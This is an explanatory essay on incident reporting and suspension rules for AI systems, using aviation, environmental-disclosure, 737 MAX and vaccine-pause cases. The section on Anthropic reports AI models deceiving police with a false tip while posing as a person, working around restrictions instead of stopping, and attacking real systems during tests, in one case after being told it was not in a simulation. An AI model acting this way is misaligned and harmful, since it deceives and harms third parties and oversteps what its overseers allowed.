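Since August 2001, Danish law has granted immunity to air traffic controllers, pilots and other aviation staff who report an incident within 72 hours, unless it involves an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. In the first year, reports from controllers rose from 15 to 980, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the increase therefore came from other, often less serious events that controllers had previously not reported.

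Pilots' reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Immunity can't explain all of that rise, because the same law made reporting compulsory. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) notes that anyone who fails to report risks a fine. Denmark therefore changed both sides of the calculation above, making it less risky to report and more risky to stay silent.

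Two other cases come closer to showing the effect of fear alone. In 1997, the Danish authority had to disclose the contents of its reports under freedom of information law. In 1998, it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers after an airliner had to abandon its takeoff in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found some fault but imposed no punishment. The aviation journalist Moxon reported that controllers' incident reports still fell by 50%.

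The Danish rules separate punishment from measures that protect the public. If a report reveals a problem with a controller's competence, the employer can still retrain them or withdraw their certification, but not as a penalty. Controllers kept reporting even though they could be taken off duty as a result. An AI law could make the same distinction by lowering a company's fine for an honest report while still letting the authority suspend the system.

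That promise would be worth less to a company than to a controller, because the suspension may cost the company far more than the fine. Anonymity is also harder to offer AI companies. NASA can describe a confusing approach to an airport without naming the pilot, but an authority needs to know which model is faulty to have it corrected.

Authorities also should not assume that a rise in reports means a rise in danger. Recorded errors by American air traffic controllers increased by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, to 1,887. According to the *Report on FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2012), the FAA attributed this mostly to better reporting, including through a new non-punitive program. If a regulator suspended the AI company with the most reported incidents, it might be punishing the company that looked hardest for them.

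### Companies that disclose environmental violations

Evidence about companies comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for those that find and disclose their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently experienced enforcement, such as an inspection, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Pressure and protection both seem to encourage disclosure, which makes sense if companies weigh the risk of being caught against the risk of disclosing. An inspection makes discovery seem more likely, and immunity reduces the legal risk of disclosing.

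*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies, and the results suggest that this was justified. But *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that companies with poor compliance records were unlikely to improve. A regulator that relaxed inspections for every company that disclosed violations would therefore be trusting some that were unlikely to improve.

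Another of their studies examined whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. Surveillance by regulators influenced companies more than threats did, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

Leniency can also go too far. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, argues that reducing punishment for companies that report themselves makes crime less likely up to a point, but that further reductions make it more likely, because a company can break the law and then confess for a light punishment.

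These studies concern companies, so they are more relevant to AI developers than the aviation figures. But the Audit Policy offers a smaller penalty for a past violation, so the studies don't show whether a company would still report a violation if the likely result were the shutdown of its main product.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how much can depend on a company's willingness to look for incidents. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes how the model posed as a person who might have information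 about the case.

Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable. But the company didn't discover the tip for more than two months, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If so, Anthropic took at least 62 of the 81 days to discover the tip and at most 19 to tell the police, and a 48-hour reporting deadline running from discovery would have shortened the delay by less than three weeks.

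On 9 October, Anthropic published a wider account of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The false tip hurt nobody and fell far below SB 53's thresholds, so Anthropic probably had no duty under that law to report it. If it didn't know about the tip, fear of a suspension order probably didn't cause the delay. The case is better evidence that companies can miss what their models do than that they hide it.

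Anthropic had already searched its records for more serious incidents. In July, it disclosed that models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search covered 481 million transcripts and turned up four such cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four test runs.

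Only Anthropic could have searched those transcripts, and it could have searched far fewer without anyone outside the company noticing. A company that expected each discovery to lead to a suspension would have less reason to search so thoroughly. Lawmakers could respond by requiring developers to keep and search such records, and by penalizing those that fail to search even if no incident is discovered.

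The company also judges how serious its own incidents are. Anthropic called its models' actions in the cybersecurity tests misaligned but narrow in scope, and unlikely to occur in ordinary use. But it also reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic published that transcript, so outsiders can check part of its assessment.

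### Reports that don't depend on the company

Employees can report incidents that their company would rather not disclose. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees, such as a sales engineer who discovers a hidden incident, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

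Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects contractors and former employees, so it covers more people than SB 53 does. But it protects only reports of breaches, and an engineer may know that a system is dangerous without knowing whether it breaks a rule.

Whistleblowers make concealment riskier for the company, so a smaller penalty for concealment is enough to make reporting the better choice. However, employees can't reveal a fault that the company never measured.

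Outside researchers can sometimes find such faults, as they did when they traced OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems registry. But they usually see only what a model does in public, and a developer can close a researcher's account if testing for dangerous behavior breaks its terms of use. Lawmakers could protect researchers who test in good faith and report what they find.

Outsiders can also check whether incidents are counted properly. After the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers in 1981 for going on strike, the FAA cited a falling number of near misses as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the agency's database, according to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*. Near misses had been rising. The FAA later raised its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589.

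The group got those reports through a freedom of information request, the kind of disclosure that halved reporting in Denmark. SB 53's exemption from such requests may encourage companies to be candid, but it prevents outsiders from making the same check in California. Denmark compromises by keeping individual reports secret and publishing anonymized annual summaries. But there are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a summary described.

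Independent auditors could check companies' reports without making them public. They would need access to a company's raw records as well as the incidents it chose to report. METR and Redwood Research lacked that access when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who could compare their own random sample of test transcripts with the company's incident log would have a good chance of noticing if the company regularly recorded serious events as minor.

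## When is it better to suspend before the facts are settled?

Even a prompt and honest report often doesn't establish what caused an incident. Suppose a hospital reports that its software gave two stroke patients too low a priority. Nobody knows yet whether a recent update caused the errors or they happened by chance. Someone has to decide whether to keep using the software while engineers investigate.

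### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on five quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the hazard is real
- *h*, the harm per day if it is real and the system keeps running
- *c*, the cost per day of doing without the system
- *r*, the one-off cost of restarting it
- *w*, the number of days the investigation takes

Waiting causes an expected harm of q × h × w. Stopping costs c × w + r, whether or not the hazard is real. Stopping is therefore better when q × h × w > c × w + r, which is the same as q > (c + r/w) / h.

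Suppose, for illustration, that a real hazard causes 20 units of harm a day (h), suspension costs 1 unit a day (c) and restarting costs 10 units (r). If the investigation takes 18 days, suspending is better when the chance of a real hazard is above about 8%. If it takes two days, the chance has to be above 30%, because the restart cost is the same but suspension prevents only two days of possible harm.

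This version of the rule slightly favours waiting because it counts a restart against every early stop. If the hazard is real, the system will have to stop and restart anyway, so an early stop adds a restart only when the alarm is false. Counting the restart only for false alarms lowers the two-day threshold to 24% and hardly changes the 18-day one.

A company and the public can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to suspend a system. The company loses revenue during a suspension, while other people suffer most of the harm if the system keeps running. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm, its own *h* is 2, and its threshold for the 18-day investigation rises from 8% to 78%. For the two-day investigation, it would not suspend the system even if it were certain of the hazard.

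### Irreversible harm and essential services

Harm that can't be undone after the investigation should have a much higher *h*. Raising *h* from 20 to 200 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8% and 3%. A daily average also fits some hazards badly. If thieves are about to copy a model's weights, a single day's delay may allow all the harm, and suspending the system the next day would achieve little.

Stops can do permanent damage too. The halt to deepwater drilling in 2010 may have contributed to the two bankruptcies that followed it.

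Losing the service can also hurt people directly, which raises *c*. If suspension does half as much harm per day as the fault would, the 18-day threshold rises to about 53%. If it does as much harm as the fault, suspension is never worthwhile, even when the hazard is certain. This is roughly the situation of a patient who depends on a faulty ventilator and has no replacement.

Under American device law, the FDA compares the risk of ending a device's distribution with the risk of continuing it before ordering a stop, and considers whether alternatives are available. On the invented figures, its legal threshold of more than 50% suits a device that patients can hardly do without, but is much too high for one with an easy substitute.

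### The Boeing 737 MAX: waiting for a fix

The first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX happened in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and expected the rewrite to take until July 2019.

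FAA staff also estimated the risk of waiting. They calculated that without new software, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The committee described this as one fatal crash every two years.

However, that rate applied to a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only 387 were in service by March 2019. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly over the whole fleet's lifetime, 387 aircraft would have about a 2% chance of a crash in seven months, or four to five expected deaths. This makes it easier to understand why the agency judged the risk "sufficiently low" to let flights continue, in the words of a document quoted in Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019).

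But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. By then, MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights; one crew had recovered, and the other had crashed. If half of all crews failed, the estimate would be 50 times as high, or about one crash before July. Two flights are far too few to establish such a rate, but they were a good reason to doubt the 1% assumption.

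Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this test with the FAA. An authority that decides whether to suspend a product has to estimate *q* and *h* from what companies tell it, so poor reporting also leads to poor decisions about suspension.

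The FAA could have tested its assumption without Boeing's help. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) criticizes the agency for varying uncertain inputs only one at a time, which misses their combined effect. Here, varying the pilots' failure rate alone would have been enough to change the risk estimate.

In written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA said the estimate was one tool among several, and that it had acted immediately by warning pilots and requiring a redesign. But the warning helped only if pilots could respond in time, and that assumption was doubtful. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, said he would have grounded the aircraft given what he knew by December 2019.

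A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing total deaths to 346. Many other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding". The next day, Boeing showed officials flight data and a part from the wreckage that linked the two crashes, and the FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

The FAA had waited for better data and had not overruled its own staff, according to a government review described in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. Its procedures didn't require it to wait. The National Academies explain that in urgent cases the FAA can act first and complete its analysis later. No MAX crashed during the three days it waited, but officials couldn't have known on 10 March that useful data would arrive so soon.

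The grounding then lasted 20 months, until November 2020. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that reviews of the two crashes identified seven safety issues, and engineers found further faults while the aircraft were on the ground, including wires that ran too close together. A suspension can therefore last much longer than the investigation officials had in mind when they ordered it. A longer suspension is more expensive, though this one also uncovered hazards that nobody had been looking for.

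The FAA moved much faster in January 2024, grounding 171 aircraft the day after a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737-9 in flight (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*). On 24 January, it approved an inspection that each aircraft had to pass before returning to service (FAA, 2024). Officials had less to argue about because the hazard was visible and inspectors knew which part to check.

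### The AstraZeneca vaccine: a week's pause

In March 2021, many European governments suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine before anyone had established that it was dangerous. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had counted 30 cases of blood clots among about 5 million recipients by 10 March, a rate no higher than in the general population. By 16 March, 17 EU member states had stopped using the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later, the EMA said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed using the vaccine after pausing for about a week.

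The hazard was real but very rare. Researchers have since linked the vaccine to an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay caused, which a rough calculation can illustrate.

Suppose a country postponed a million injections by a week. Even if the vaccine had caused all 30 clotting cases, about six would be expected per million injections. In January 2021, the countries that later paused were recording about 350 infections a day per million people, so a million unvaccinated people could expect about 2,450 in a week. If the vaccine would have prevented all of these infections, the pause led to more deaths than it prevented if more than about one infection in 400 was fatal. This calculation counts every clot as a death.

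COVID-19 was much deadlier than that for old people and less deadly for young people. The calculation is crude, because infection rates had changed by March and no vaccine prevents every infection, but it suggests that making the same decision for all ages was a mistake. In April, 12 of the 28 countries in one study restricted the vaccine's use in younger people, which limited the main risk without denying it to those who needed it most.

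Critics of the pause worried most that it would frighten people away from vaccination. In the rule, lost trust is part of *r*, because fewer people may be willing to use a product once it returns to the market. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) tested this by comparing 19 countries that paused with nine that didn't, before and after the pause.

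The pause reduced uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine by an estimated 0.52% and uptake of both doses by an estimated 1.49%, but neither effect was statistically significant. The comparison could have missed a loss of confidence that spread across borders, since people in the nine other countries also heard about the pauses. It also left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine.

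Trust in the AstraZeneca vaccine did suffer. Jain and Lorgelly cite a poll from the week of the pauses in which people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to consider it unsafe than safe. A study of Italy, cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, found that the suspension shifted people towards Pfizer's vaccine. Overall vaccination may have held up because a substitute was available. A company whose AI system goes offline for a week might similarly lose customers to a competitor, even if people use such systems as much as before.

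### How laws limit mistaken stops

Authorities will sometimes stop a safe product, and the law can protect companies from this. Some protections delay the stop, while others apply only once it has begun.

| Safeguard | Example | When it applies | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing before the order | US consumer product recalls | Before the stop | Can add years |
| Notice to the company | Ordinary EU market surveillance orders | Before the stop | Adds at least ten working days |
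| Court approval | Closing a dangerous US workplace | Before the stop | Depends on the judge |
| Hearing after the order | FDA stop orders for devices | After the stop | No delay to the stop |
| Objections and Commission review | Articles 79 and 81 of the EU AI Act | After the first national measure | No delay there, but can delay other countries |
| Expiry date | Emergency orders under the US Clean Air Act | After the stop | No delay, and forces a later decision |
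| Partial restriction | California's limits on driverless cars | Instead of a full stop | Can make earlier action easier |
| Compensation | Not provided in Articles 79 and 81 | After the stop | Depends on who pays |

A hearing before the stop leaves people exposed to the hazard while the parties argue. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the hazard is real, with the same invented figures as before. EU authorities must normally give ten working days' notice, and waiting those two weeks or so causes an expected harm of 70 (0.25 × 20 × 14). Stopping the system for that time and hearing the company in the meantime would cost 24. A prior hearing makes more sense when the hazard is mild or a stop would be very expensive, but a company that contests a recall can prolong the process for years, as Amazon did.

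For medical devices, the main protection is a hearing, which the FDA must offer the company after a stop order and before adding a recall (Federal Register, 1994). The quick, reversible step therefore comes first, and the company can argue its case before the more expensive one.

Companies can also negotiate informally with the FDA before it issues the order, as The Gray Sheet's *Device Cease Distribution/Notification Order Procedures Allow for 11th-Hour Negotiations* explains. These talks might correct an obvious mistake or lead to a voluntary recall within days. They could also give a company that is unwilling to recall the device more time to sell it.

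Under the AI Act, the European Commission reviews a national measure after it has taken effect. An objection within three months, or within 30 days if the measure concerns a prohibited practice, starts the Union safeguard procedure. Under *Article 81*, the Commission then consults the national authority and the operator, evaluates the measure, and decides within six months, or 60 days for prohibited practices, whether it was justified.

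If the Commission approves the measure, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures against the system. If it rejects the measure, the country that imposed it must withdraw it. A mistaken ban could therefore last about six months in one country, and a correct one could take as long to become binding elsewhere, although other authorities may act sooner on their own evidence.

The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. *Chapter VII Post-Market Surveillance, Vigilance and Market Surveillance*, part of the EU's rules for laboratory tests and other diagnostic devices, treats a disputed national measure as justified if the Commission hasn't decided within eight months. Article 81 of the AI Act has no such default, so a missed deadline could leave the company and other countries uncertain.

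Courts can also review a stop afterwards, but a lawsuit may take longer than the stop. The lawsuit over the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, ended without a ruling. An authority could issue a series of short, poorly justified suspensions without having to defend one in court. Requiring it to publish its reasons within a few days would make that harder without delaying the stop.

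An expiry date limits how long a mistaken order can last. The limit is 60 days for Clean Air Act orders and 30 days for consumer product injunctions. The order against Anthropic had no end date, and the company objected that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify the order.

A fixed time limit on an emergency order may expire before the investigation is finished. Sixty days after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing still had 18 months of work to do. An emergency order should therefore be renewable, but only if the authority can show what it has learned and why the hazard remains. The authority could then act early on weak evidence, but could not keep renewing the order on that evidence alone.

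Partial restrictions limit the damage from a mistake from the first day. Suppose a restriction, such as limiting a driverless car to slower roads, might prevent 80% of the harm at a fifth of the cost of a full stop. Using the earlier figures and an 18-day investigation, the restriction is worth imposing if the chance of a real hazard is above about 2%, and a full stop is better only above about 31%. Between those two figures, an authority that could impose only a full stop or nothing would have to make a worse decision. A partial restriction works only if the authority knows which part of the service is dangerous.

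Compensation changes who pays for a mistaken stop, though it doesn't make the stop shorter. A company that knew the state would cover its losses from a false alarm would have less reason to hide a fault or contest a suspension order. The money would have to come from general public funds, because an authority that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate to act. Lawmakers could also refuse to compensate companies that withheld information. If Boeing had disclosed its 2012 simulator test, for example, the FAA would have had less to find out after the first crash.
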